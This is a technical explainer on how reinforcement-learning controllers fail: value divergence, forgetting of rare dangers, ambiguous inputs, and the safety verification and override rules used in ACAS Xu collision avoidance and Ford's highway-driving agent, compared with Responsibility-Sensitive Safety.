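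$$w+\alpha\,(2\gamma w-w)=\big(1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big)\,w$$

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, every update multiplies *w* by 1.08. Starting from 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. Each update raises the first state's value toward its target, but because the two states share a parameter, it raises the target by more. If the agent learned from its own current behaviour, it would also update the second state several times for every update of the first, and those updates would bring *w* back to zero.

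*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the problem to the lack of a fixed objective. A bootstrapping method builds its targets from its own estimates, so an error can reinforce itself. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Boyan and Moore, 1994) reported that computing values by repeated Bellman updates with function approximation could produce "an entirely wrong policy" even in very benign cases. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) reported that the conditions under which deep Q-learning diverges were still not well understood. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes divergence as a possible consequence of the triad.

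To find out how often value estimates diverge in practice, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each, for a total of about 57,000 runs. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded that limit.

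Estimates did not grow without bound in any run, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which used no target network, and about 10% of runs with Double DQN. Estimates often rose above a million and later returned to plausible values. The two-state example does the same when given one extra adjustable parameter, which may partly explain why large networks recover. Runs with soft divergence usually scored worse, but some agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the ranking of their actions was still roughly right.

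These figures use a lenient standard for safety. A run passes if its estimates stay within 100, but an error of 0.37 on each of two actions is enough to make the car take the lane change with a 5% crash risk. The 10% for Double DQN is the share of runs with impossible values, and doesn't include any other runs whose errors were large enough to cause a dangerous choice.

Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs when the target contained one real reward before bootstrapping from an estimate, but in only 21% when it contained ten. Ten-reward targets would also propagate the effect of a crash back ten steps in a single update. However, they are noisier, and the ten recorded steps may include random actions or ones the current agent would no longer take.

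Training a Q-network more often on rare experiences that it predicts badly, such as near-collisions, can make soft divergence more common, even though it seems a natural remedy for missing data. When van Hasselt and colleagues replayed badly predicted experiences more often in the 2018 experiments, the training data moved further from the agent's own behaviour. The rate of soft divergence with Double DQN rose from 2% with no such preference to 23% with the strongest one. Giving the replayed experiences less weight in each update reduced the problem but did not remove it.

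### Forgetting

A network can also learn that an action is dangerous and later forget it. Once an agent avoids crashes, it stops adding them to its memory, and new experiences replace the old ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues' agents kept the last million experiences and trained on batches of 32. If such an agent crashed once in 100,000 decisions, its memory would hold about ten crashes, and roughly one batch in 3,100 would contain one. After a million decisions without a crash, its memory would contain none. Meanwhile, every update for ordinary states can change the scores for states near the danger.

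*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple task called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes upwards to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, she moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. Her reward is her position, so she earns more the higher she climbs, but beyond 1 she falls off a cliff and the episode ends. She also falls if she goes below 0. Each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

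The correct policy is to move right below some threshold position and left above it. A deep Q-learning agent finds a good policy quickly, but with further training it starts moving right from every position, which takes it from the middle of the hill to the cliff in about 50 turns. The falls add new examples of the danger to its memory and it learns to avoid the edge again, but then those examples also begin to disappear. The reward makes this worse because moving right brings more reward everywhere the agent still visits. Once the cliff examples are gone, the network is likely to extend that pattern to the edge.

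Lipton and colleagues saw the same problem in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect agent would never drop the pole, but the deep Q-learning agent settled at a constant rate of failures per turn. A larger penalty for failure doesn't solve this, because the penalty is lost when the experience that carried it is removed from memory. Keeping every experience only delays the problem, because the dangerous ones make up a share of the total that shrinks toward zero. Lipton and colleagues also tried drawing the catastrophic states from memory more often, but this did no better than ordinary deep Q-learning.

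Their remedy is a second network that estimates the probability *F* that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a "danger" memory and the episode's earlier states into a "safe" memory. The second network trains on equal numbers from both. The danger memory never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The algorithm subtracts λ*F*(*s′*) from the Q-network's training target, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. An action that leads towards a state in the danger memory therefore keeps a low target even when the Q-network's own memory holds no recent example.

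With this danger model, agents in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs, and agents in Cart-Pole far outperformed ordinary deep Q-learning if the warning came early enough. When the danger model covered only the last five steps before a failure, some agents kept failing often because the warning began too late to save the pole. Extending it to 20 steps gave the agents time to react.

Lipton and colleagues got mixed results on Atari games, where they counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent earned more reward and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it learned to score while the ordinary agent earned nothing in the same time. In Seaquest, it earned more reward but lost lives about as often as before. The danger model only changes the reward, so the agent can still choose an action that leads to catastrophe if the action earns enough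 points.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the danger model reduces performance only slightly if the best policy seldom comes near danger. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward per step is at most λε, where ε is the share of time the best policy spends in danger states, meaning states from which a catastrophe is reachable in a few steps. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so the bound guarantees nothing once that share reaches 2.5%. This is a serious restriction for driving, where a car with another car in the next lane is always in a danger state, since one turn of the wheel would cause a collision. The danger model also has to be trained on catastrophes, and it can reliably warn only of the kinds in its training data.

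It is unclear how fast a network trained for highway driving would forget, because the clearest demonstrations use toy tasks and small networks with a single hidden layer. Schaul and colleagues showed the underlying mechanism in larger agents by measuring the choices that changed as a side effect of single updates, but they did not measure whether the agents returned to catastrophic choices.

Freezing the network stops the forgetting but preserves whatever errors the network has at that moment. An engineer can save copies during training and choose the best. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested their agents every million steps and chose the copy with the highest score. In Adventure Seeker, however, a copy that had begun to forget the cliff could still score well in a short test, because an agent that starts at 0.25 needs about 75 moves to the right to reach the edge. A test that started near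 the edge would reveal the forgetting immediately.

### Missing or ambiguous inputs

The remaining cause lies in the network's inputs, not in the training algorithm. If two situations produce the same inputs, the network must give the same scores in both, even when only one calls for braking. This problem is known as state aliasing. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011), in *On Learning with Imperfect Representations*, found it in several of the practical applications of reinforcement learning they surveyed.

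Suppose the network's inputs include distances and speeds but not the condition of the road. A car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 160 metres from a stationary lorry. On a dry road it needs 112.5 metres to stop, as in the earlier example, so it can safely hold its speed for one more second. On a wet road, where braking slows it by 3 metres per second every second instead of 4, it needs 150 metres. If it holds its speed for one second on the wet road and then brakes, it has only 130 metres left and will hit the lorry at about 11 metres per second.

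A network trained on both wet and dry roads learns an average weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 100, holding speed for that second gives 1 more reward than braking, and 2% of the training situations are wet. The crash comes about seven steps later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96. Holding speed is therefore worth about 0.04 more than braking, so the network always holds speed, which makes a crash certain on a wet road.

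This average is correct for the inputs the network receives. Unbiased targets, a perfect memory or more data from the same mixture of roads would not change the network's choice. If 3% of the training situations were wet, the expected cost would rise to about 1.43 and the network would learn to brake, but it would also brake earlier than necessary on every dry road.

The direct remedy is to give the network the missing information. The Atari agents receive the last four frames of the game because a single frame cannot show which way an object is moving. A car could likewise use a road-surface sensor, or its own recent braking, to tell a wet road from a dry one. Some facts, such as whether the driver ahead is about to brake, have no such sensor. Each added input also multiplies the situations that the training data must cover. With the road surface included, the network can learn a separate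 value for holding speed on a wet road, but only from 2% of its experience.

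## Aircraft collision avoidance: a case where the correct values are known

Nobody knows the true Q-values in highway driving, so when a network makes a bad choice, it is hard to tell whether the reward, the training data, bootstrapping or the network's limited size caused it. In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can calculate the values before training the network. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that warn of a possible collision and advise a manoeuvre. Its designers treat an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. They use dynamic programming, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation described earlier, to build a large table with the Q-value of every advisory for a grid of situations. If engineers then train a network to reproduce the table, they can compare each of the network's scores with the matching entry.

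Training such a network is ordinary supervised learning. The targets are fixed numbers, so bootstrapping cannot spread errors from one state to another. The training data includes every grid point, so it covers rare dangerous situations as well as common ones throughout training. The two remaining sources of error are that the network has far fewer parameters than the table has entries, so it cannot match them all, and that it also produces scores between grid points, where the table has no entries.

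The table's values are correct only for the model and reward that the designers chose. The reward balances the risk of a collision against needless alerts, so even the table does not rule out collisions. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes a simplified system whose calculated policy tended to advise "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent and unavoidable, presumably because an alert still carried a penalty and could no longer help. The researchers worked around this by taking the advisory for six seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and using it at all later moments too.

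### Compressing the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes its seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system scores five possible advisories and issues the one with the highest score: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. Some descriptions, such as *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reverse the sign, so the lowest score marks the best advisory.

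The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it had 120 million grid points with five scores each, which took more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and the network built by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen needed 2.4 megabytes.

An ordinary squared error turned out to be a poor way to train it, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores. The network kept the table's choice in only 72–74% of the states where the table advises a turn. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily if they narrowed the gap between the best advisory and the others. A later version of this penalty, from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, shows how it works. Let *e* be the network's score minus the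 table's, and *N* the number of advisories. The penalty is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{best advisory scored too high, or another too low}\\ 40\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{another advisory scored too high}\\ 40\,(N-1)\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{best advisory scored too low}\end{cases}$$

With five advisories, an error of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25 in the harmless direction, 30 if it raises the estimated value of a wrong advisory, and 120 if it lowers that of the right one. In the 2018 experiments, this lopsided penalty raised the network's agreement with the table on turns to 90–94%. Over the whole grid, the network chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the points, or about 2.4 million points.

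Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen then tested the table and the networks in simulated encounters with sensor noise. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically. One large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. They also updated the table between the two rounds of tests.

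| System | Encounters simulated | Near mid-air collisions per million | Encounters with a reversed advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 154.6 | 0.74% |
| One large network | 1.5 million | 127.2 | 0.69% |
| Updated table | 10 million | 147.2 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 10 million | 184.6 | 4.75% |
| 45 networks, smoother training data | 10 million | 156.4 | 4.35% |
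| 45 networks, final version | 10 million | 145.1 | 3.14% |

The first set of 45 networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table it was meant to reproduce. The reward and the encounters were the same, so the excess came from the approximation. Part of it came from a penalty of up to 15 points that the table applied to "clear of conflict" while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty began and ended abruptly, and because the networks were continuous functions, they fitted the jump badly and made errors elsewhere too. Removing the penalty from the training data and subtracting it from the networks' output afterwards eliminated most of the excess.

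The lopsided training penalty also widened the gaps between the advisories' scores so much that the adjustments engineers make to those scores in operation often no longer changed the choice. One such adjustment lowers the scores of weak turns after a strong one so that an alert does not end too early. The researchers solved this by applying the adjustments before deciding which advisory the network should learn to rank first.

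The final version had about 21 fewer near-collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim of equal performance therefore holds for the collision rate, but the networks reversed their advice somewhat more often.

A departure from the table can prevent a collision as well as cause one, so the two systems can fail in different encounters even though their rates are equal. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen show two cases in which the network avoided a near-collision and the table did not. In one, the network issued an alert seven seconds earlier, and in the other it chose the opposite turn. The table used the nearest entry for situations between grid points, and the researchers credit the network with a better transition between entries.

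### Proofs for the simplified systems

Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer released two simplified open-source systems. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) advises climbs and descents. Their networks' advisories matched the table's at 97.9% of the grid points for HCAS and 94.9% for VCAS.

In the vertical study, Julian and colleagues called an advisory "safeable" if a later one could still prevent a collision. They searched for cases where the network would issue an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable one existed, which is an unsafe action in the sense defined earlier. They divided the regions where this could happen into 42,032 small pieces and checked them with Reluplex, a program that either finds an input that produces a specified output or proves that there is none. It found 3,957 counterexamples, most of them cases where the network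 would issue "clear of conflict".

These are about 9% of the searches, but that share is a poor guide to how often an aircraft would meet such a situation. To make the search possible, the researchers also drew the dangerous regions slightly too large, so some counterexamples may lie just outside the truly dangerous regions. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) later presented a network whose structure prevents an unsafeable advisory from getting the highest score, and reported no violations on VCAS.

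The system issues a new advisory every second, and each one changes the situation in which the next applies, so checking single advisories does not show how an encounter ends. Closed-loop verification also includes the aircraft's movements. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), no closed-loop proof had yet covered all starting positions for the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

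Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible situations into small cells and determined which advisories the network could issue anywhere in each cell. They then worked forwards, using these advisories to calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set contained no collision cell, the system was safe. The method overestimates which cells are reachable, so a successful proof is reliable, but a failed one does not show that a collision can happen.

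The researchers proved HCAS safe when its own aircraft flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and VCAS safe against an intruder in level flight. The VCAS proof still held when accelerations differed from those assumed by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. If the pilot reacted three seconds late, the advisory could switch between climbing and descending until the aircraft met. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof. When the measured position could be wrong by 5%, the researchers could no longer prove HCAS safe, because in many cells it could advise a strong turn in either direction. They also could not prove it safe against an intruder flying at the same speed.

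Some of these limits arise because the table accepts a small risk in exchange for fewer alerts, while a proof of this kind fails if a collision has any probability of happening. To prove HCAS safe when turn rates could vary slightly, Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts, calculated a new table and trained new networks on it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead sought probabilistic guarantees for the vertical system, which suit a table that accepts some risk.

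### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They assumed ideal conditions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that carries out every turn exactly and immediately. Any failure under these conditions therefore cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow pilot.

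Their search started from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 small sets.
2. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn that the aircraft was making.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on them, keeping only the states in which the networks would have issued that turn.
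4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until no states were left, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. The system is inactive beyond that distance, so every encounter starts there.
5. If a path led back that far, they replayed it forwards on the original networks without rounding.

Rounding leaves a limited number of inputs to check, so the researchers could run the networks instead of analysing their internal structure. Working backwards also avoids examining the many encounters that never come near a collision.

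The search found collisions with the original networks, usually in less than a minute. In one, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second. The aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. When the two are about 54,500 feet apart, the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns until the aircraft has turned back into the intruder's path 54 seconds later. The advisories caused this collision, because the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight, based on a calculation from the published positions and speeds.

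Bak and Tran then proved safety under narrower conditions, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But the proof covers only a system that rounds its inputs before passing them to the networks, and they note that it does not carry over to the original networks. The rounded system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they also found a collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks.

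### What random simulation misses

Bak and Tran also drew encounters at random over the full range of speeds and directions, under the same ideal conditions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and 100 more in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and were due to lose vertical separation later.

When the aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 17.07 unsafe paths on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When they were at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. At that rate, an engineer who ran a single batch would have about a 93% chance of seeing no collision.

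More simulation might not reveal the full range of failures. At the same altitude, the fastest aircraft to collide in 150 million random encounters was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. The slowest intruder in a random collision was flying at 928 feet per second, but the search found one at 390. An engineer who relied on the simulations might wrongly conclude that only slow aircraft facing very fast intruders are at risk.

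The backward search shows that a collision can happen, but not how often. Bak and Tran's random encounters don't show this either, because real aircraft are not spread evenly over all speeds and directions. The 2018 simulations are a better guide to the average risk because they drew on a model of real manoeuvres, but they are a poor guide to rare failures.

### Did the network or the table cause the collisions?

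In their paper's title, Bak and Tran blame the compression, but they ran their unsafe encounters only on the networks. If the original table would have issued the same advisories, the table is at fault. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared networks with tables at every grid point of the simplified systems, but they did not run the ACAS Xu table on these encounters either.

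In one collision, the aircraft is flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113, on courses that would bring them within about 490 feet of each other. The system advises a weak right turn at its first decision after the intruder comes into range, but the two still collide 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help.

However, the published positions and speeds show that there was still enough time. Under the same ideal conditions, a strong right turn, begun at that moment and held, would have kept the aircraft about 4,000 feet apart, and a strong left turn about 6,500 feet. The system ranked the weak right turn above both of these safe options, although it moved the aircraft mostly along the intruder's path instead of away from it. The table may have ranked them the same way, because its values also depend on the penalty for alerts and on how the designers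 expected intruders to move.

In another collision, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, just as the intruder's direction passes directly behind the aircraft. The number that represents the direction then jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A properly built table would hold the same scores at both ends of the scale, because they describe the same direction. A network treats them as two distant inputs and can score them differently. If the jump caused the collision, the fault is probably an approximation error that comes from how engineers coded the angle. Using the angle's sine and cosine as inputs would remove the jump.

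The cause of the turn back into the intruder's path is harder to identify. A table that allows for the intruder turning could advise a precautionary turn even when straight flight would be safe. Simulating the encounter from the same starting position with the table in place of the network would help show whether the turn came from the table or from the network's errors in approximating it. If the aircraft following the table avoided the collision, one could find the first second in which the table and the network gave different advisories and compare their scores there. If it also collided, a more accurate network would not have helped.

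The clearest evidence that approximation error causes collisions therefore comes from the 2018 simulations, where the networks had 25% more collisions than the table in the same kinds of encounter. Bak and Tran show that the finished system still has dangerous rankings, but they don't show which of them the network introduced.

### Safety Nets

If engineers know the right advisory at every grid point, they can find all of a network's errors there and store the corrections. In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a study of this method, which is called a Safety Net. They trained 40 networks for HCAS and nine for VCAS, ran them at every grid point and stored the correct advisory for each wrong answer in a lookup table. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the table, the system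 issues the stored advisory, and otherwise it issues the network's.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | about 2.15 million | about 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

As an override, a Safety Net uses a list of the network's known errors as its monitor and the table's choice as its fallback action. It has no coverage gap on the grid, because the researchers tested every point and knew the right answer for each. A network with more errors would only need a longer list. Unlike a shield, which checks actions against a safety requirement, a Safety Net restores whatever action the table prescribes, even if that action is a mistake.

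Christensen and colleagues got the smallest lists by training the networks to name the best advisory instead of reproducing all the scores. This suits a system that only needs the ranking, but it discards the values that ACAS X uses to combine advice about several intruders. If those values aren't needed, the network may be unnecessary at this scale. An array with one byte per grid point could hold every correct advisory in about 2.2 megabytes for HCAS and 36 for VCAS, and each array would be smaller than the corresponding Safety Net as built. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the array.

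Between grid points, the guarantee is only that the system uses the advisory for the nearest grid point. The network never receives the exact situation, so it can't make an unexpected choice there, but that advisory may not suit the intruder's actual position. HCAS has grid points every 9 degrees of direction. At a distance of 40,000 feet, neighbouring points are about 6,300 feet apart, so an intruder can be more than 3,000 feet to the side of the position the system uses to choose its advisory. At 1,000 feet, the sideways error is at most about 80 feet. The two encounters in which the 2018 table failed and the network succeeded suggest that such rounding can matter.

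Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net for part of ACAS Xu that covered the space between grid points. Its builders divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verification programs to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They stored the table's entries for every box that failed this check. They did this only for two aircraft at fixed speeds with no vertical separation left.

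Agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft avoid each other. The HCAS version in the 2026 study fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety for aircraft flying at equal speeds. The fixed speed also means that the study doesn't cover the fast intruders in Bak and Tran's collisions. A grid of similar spacing for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a real aircraft.

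The method fails much earlier for highway driving. On the ten-level grid described above, a computer checking a billion situations per second would need about 32 billion years to test the network once. There would also be no table of correct actions to compare the network's choices with.

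## A hand-written override in detail: highway driving

Highway driving has no table of correct actions, so the Ford researchers wrote a few rules about distances, speeds and lanes. If the network chooses an action that breaks a rule, the override replaces it. The rules are short enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows when the override comes in time and when it comes too late.

### The network and its rules

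The Q-network of Nageshrao and colleagues drives on a simulated three-lane highway. It tracks up to six other cars, the nearest one ahead and the nearest one behind in each lane. For each car it receives the distance and relative speed, both along the road and across it, which makes 24 numbers. The other three inputs are its own car's speed, sideways position and sideways speed. No input describes the road surface or how hard another car is braking.

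Each of the 12 actions combines a speed command (accelerate at 2 m/s², hold speed, brake at 2 m/s² or brake hard at 4 m/s²) with a lane command (stay in lane, move left or move right). The network, trained with Double DQN, chooses an action every second, and a conventional controller steers the car. A lane change takes five seconds.

Before the car carries out an action, the override applies three rules:

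1. **Distance.** Let *d* be the distance to another car and *v* the speed at which the gap is closing. The rule requires
$$d-T_{\min}\,v>d_{\min}$$
with $T_{\min}$ = 3 seconds and $d_{\min}$ = 15 metres. If the gap to the car ahead (the leader) fails this test and the agent's car is the faster of the two, the override picks the speed command. It brakes hard if the time to collision, *d*/*v*, is at most 2 seconds, brakes gently if it is between 2 and 3 seconds, and otherwise holds the speed.
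2. **Lane edge.** A car in the left-most lane may not change lane to the left, and a car in the right-most lane may not change lane to the right.
3. **Lane change.** The override applies the distance test to the car ahead and to the nearest cars ahead and behind in the target lane. If any of them fails, the lane change does not start. The test repeats every second during the manoeuvre, and a failure sends the car back towards its old lane.

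The lane-edge rule is the simplest and most dependable because it needs no prediction. It blocks a move into a barrier beside the car, however inaccurate the network's score for that move is. But it does not block a move into a lane that is open beside the car but closed further ahead, such as the lane change with a 5% crash risk.

Turning back from a lane change takes time too. If the test fails three seconds into the five-second change, the car is three-fifths of the way across. Returning at the same sideways speed takes three more seconds, while finishing the change would take two. The rule also doesn't check the car behind in the old lane, which may have moved closer.

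### When the fallback brakes

The distance rule requires that the gap still be more than 15 metres three seconds from now if neither car changes speed. The required distance therefore grows linearly with the closing speed, but the distance needed to brake grows with the square of that speed, so the rule triggers too late at high closing speeds.

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry needed 112.5 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², which is also the hardest the Ford car can brake. At that closing speed, the rule requires a gap of more than 105 metres. At 120 metres the car passes the test, but if it holds its speed for one more second, it can no longer avoid the collision. It is then 90 metres away and fails the test, but the time to collision is exactly 3 seconds, so the override brakes only gently. It brakes gently again a second later, and hard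 only after that. By this calculation the car hits the lorry at about 20 m/s, compared with 13 m/s if it had braked hard from 90 metres.

The gradual fallback can even cause a collision that hard braking would have prevented. Suppose the car is 60 metres behind a leader driving at constant speed and is closing the gap at 20 m/s. Hard braking would match the leader's speed by the time the gap had shrunk by 50 metres. The override instead brakes gently for the first two seconds, and the car hits the leader at a relative speed of about 8 m/s.

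At lower closing speeds the fallback prevents the collision but lets the car get very close. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 25 metres behind a leader driving steadily at 25 m/s. The rule fails at once, because 25 − 3 × 5 = 10. But the time to collision is 5 seconds, so the override holds the speed and first brakes when the gap has shrunk to 15 metres. One second of gentle braking raises the time to collision above 3 seconds, and the override holds the speed again. If the car stays in its lane, this cycle repeats until it is only 3 metres behind the leader.

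As written, the rule replaces every speed command from the network. If the network had chosen to brake hard at 25 metres, the override would have made the car hold its speed instead. The engineers could avoid this by having the override keep any braking command at least as strong as its own.

In normal driving, the network's training should keep the car further back. Nageshrao and colleagues reduce the reward when the car is closer than a safe distance, which is 40 metres in their plotted example for 30 m/s, and also penalise following less than 1.3 seconds behind. When the network has failed to learn to keep its distance, the override's thresholds determine what the car does.

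### What the first Ford study measured

Nageshrao and colleagues compare training runs with and without the override, but do not report how often the trained car crashed in either case. With the override, the average reward levelled off at about −0.025 per decision (the maximum is zero) after about 2,000 episodes. Without it, the network never learned to drive acceptably, and training "always resulted in collision".

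This shows that the override helped the network learn, but not how many crashes the override prevents after training. Measuring that would require testing one trained network in the same traffic with the override on and off. The researchers counted how often the override intervened after training, but that count includes false alarms and leaves out every dangerous action that satisfied the rules.

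In light traffic, the trained network had a higher average speed than a simple controller built from the fallback rule with an added acceleration command. This advantage disappeared as traffic became denser and lane changes offered little benefit.

In the simulation, between one and 30 cars started at random positions within 250 metres of the agent's car. They had different top speeds and sometimes changed lane at random. But none of them ever ran into the car ahead in its own lane, so the override was never tested against a driver who failed to brake, as real drivers sometimes do.

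### When the leader brakes

The distance rule assumes that both cars keep their present speeds, so it can fail under sudden braking even when the closing speed is modest. Suppose an engineer lowers $T_{\min}$ to 2 seconds and the minimum gap to 10 metres so that the car can use smaller gaps. The car is again travelling at 30 m/s, 25 metres behind a leader at 25 m/s. The gap passes the test because 25 − 2 × 5 = 15, which is more than 10.

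The leader then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25² / (2 × 8), or about 39 metres. Even if the car brakes at the same instant, at 6 m/s², it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. It would have to start about 36 metres behind the leader to avoid a collision, but it is only 25 metres behind, so it hits the leader after about three seconds, at about 11 m/s.

Ford's thresholds require a gap of more than 30 metres here, which is still too short. With a gap of 31 metres, the car passes the test but the same braking ends in a collision at about 8 m/s. If the car could brake at only 4 m/s², like the one in the Ford simulation, it would need a gap of about 73 metres.

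Ford engineers later described a simulated failure of this kind in *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022). The agent's car and another car are both travelling at 70 miles per hour (31 m/s) when the network starts a lane change. Two seconds later, the other car brakes at 0.35 g (about 3.4 m/s²) for three seconds. The rule-based override reacts too late and the cars collide.

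The car in the 2019 study could brake harder than this, so lack of braking power is unlikely to be the cause. A likelier cause is that the rule uses only the current closing speed, so it underestimates how fast the gap will shrink as the other car slows. When both cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the rule requires only its minimum gap. As the other car slows, the closing speed rises by 3.4 m/s every second.

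The 2022 chapter calls the hand-written filter "brittle" because engineers design such rules for particular threats and may miss others. In the same test, an override that calculates its correction from a model of the cars' motion avoided the collision.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A stricter rule would require enough distance to avoid a collision if the car ahead braked hard at any moment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes such a rule as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of formal driving rules. The Ford researchers describe their rules as similar to RSS, but the two distance rules differ considerably.

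RSS assumes that the leader brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind takes some time to react, may even accelerate during that time, and then brakes with at least a stated strength. The safe distance is the one at which the cars still don't touch:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's largest acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the weakest braking the rear car will apply, and $b_f$ is the strongest braking the front car is assumed to apply. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

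With a reaction time of one second, no acceleration during that time, and the same braking strengths as before, the car at 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s needs a safe distance of 30 + 75 − 39, or about 66 metres. This is more than twice the distance under Ford's rule. If the car could accelerate at 2 m/s² during its reaction time, it would need about 77 metres.

When the gap becomes smaller than the safe distance, the rear car must respond. During the reaction time, its acceleration must not exceed *a*. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this procedure never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not brake harder than $b_f$ or drive backwards. Their proof starts from a safe gap and shows that each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response prevents a collision until the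 gap is safe again or the rear car stops. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to these distances, with separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

The proof depends on the braking figures. On a wet road that limits the car's braking to 4 m/s², its braking distance rises from 75 to 112.5 metres and the safe distance to about 103 metres. If the wet road weakened the leader's braking in the same proportion, about 84 metres would be enough, but that isn't guaranteed, because the leader may have better tyres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for rain, ice and snow. The car then needs information about the road surface, the same input the network lacked when it braked too late in the earlier wet-road example.

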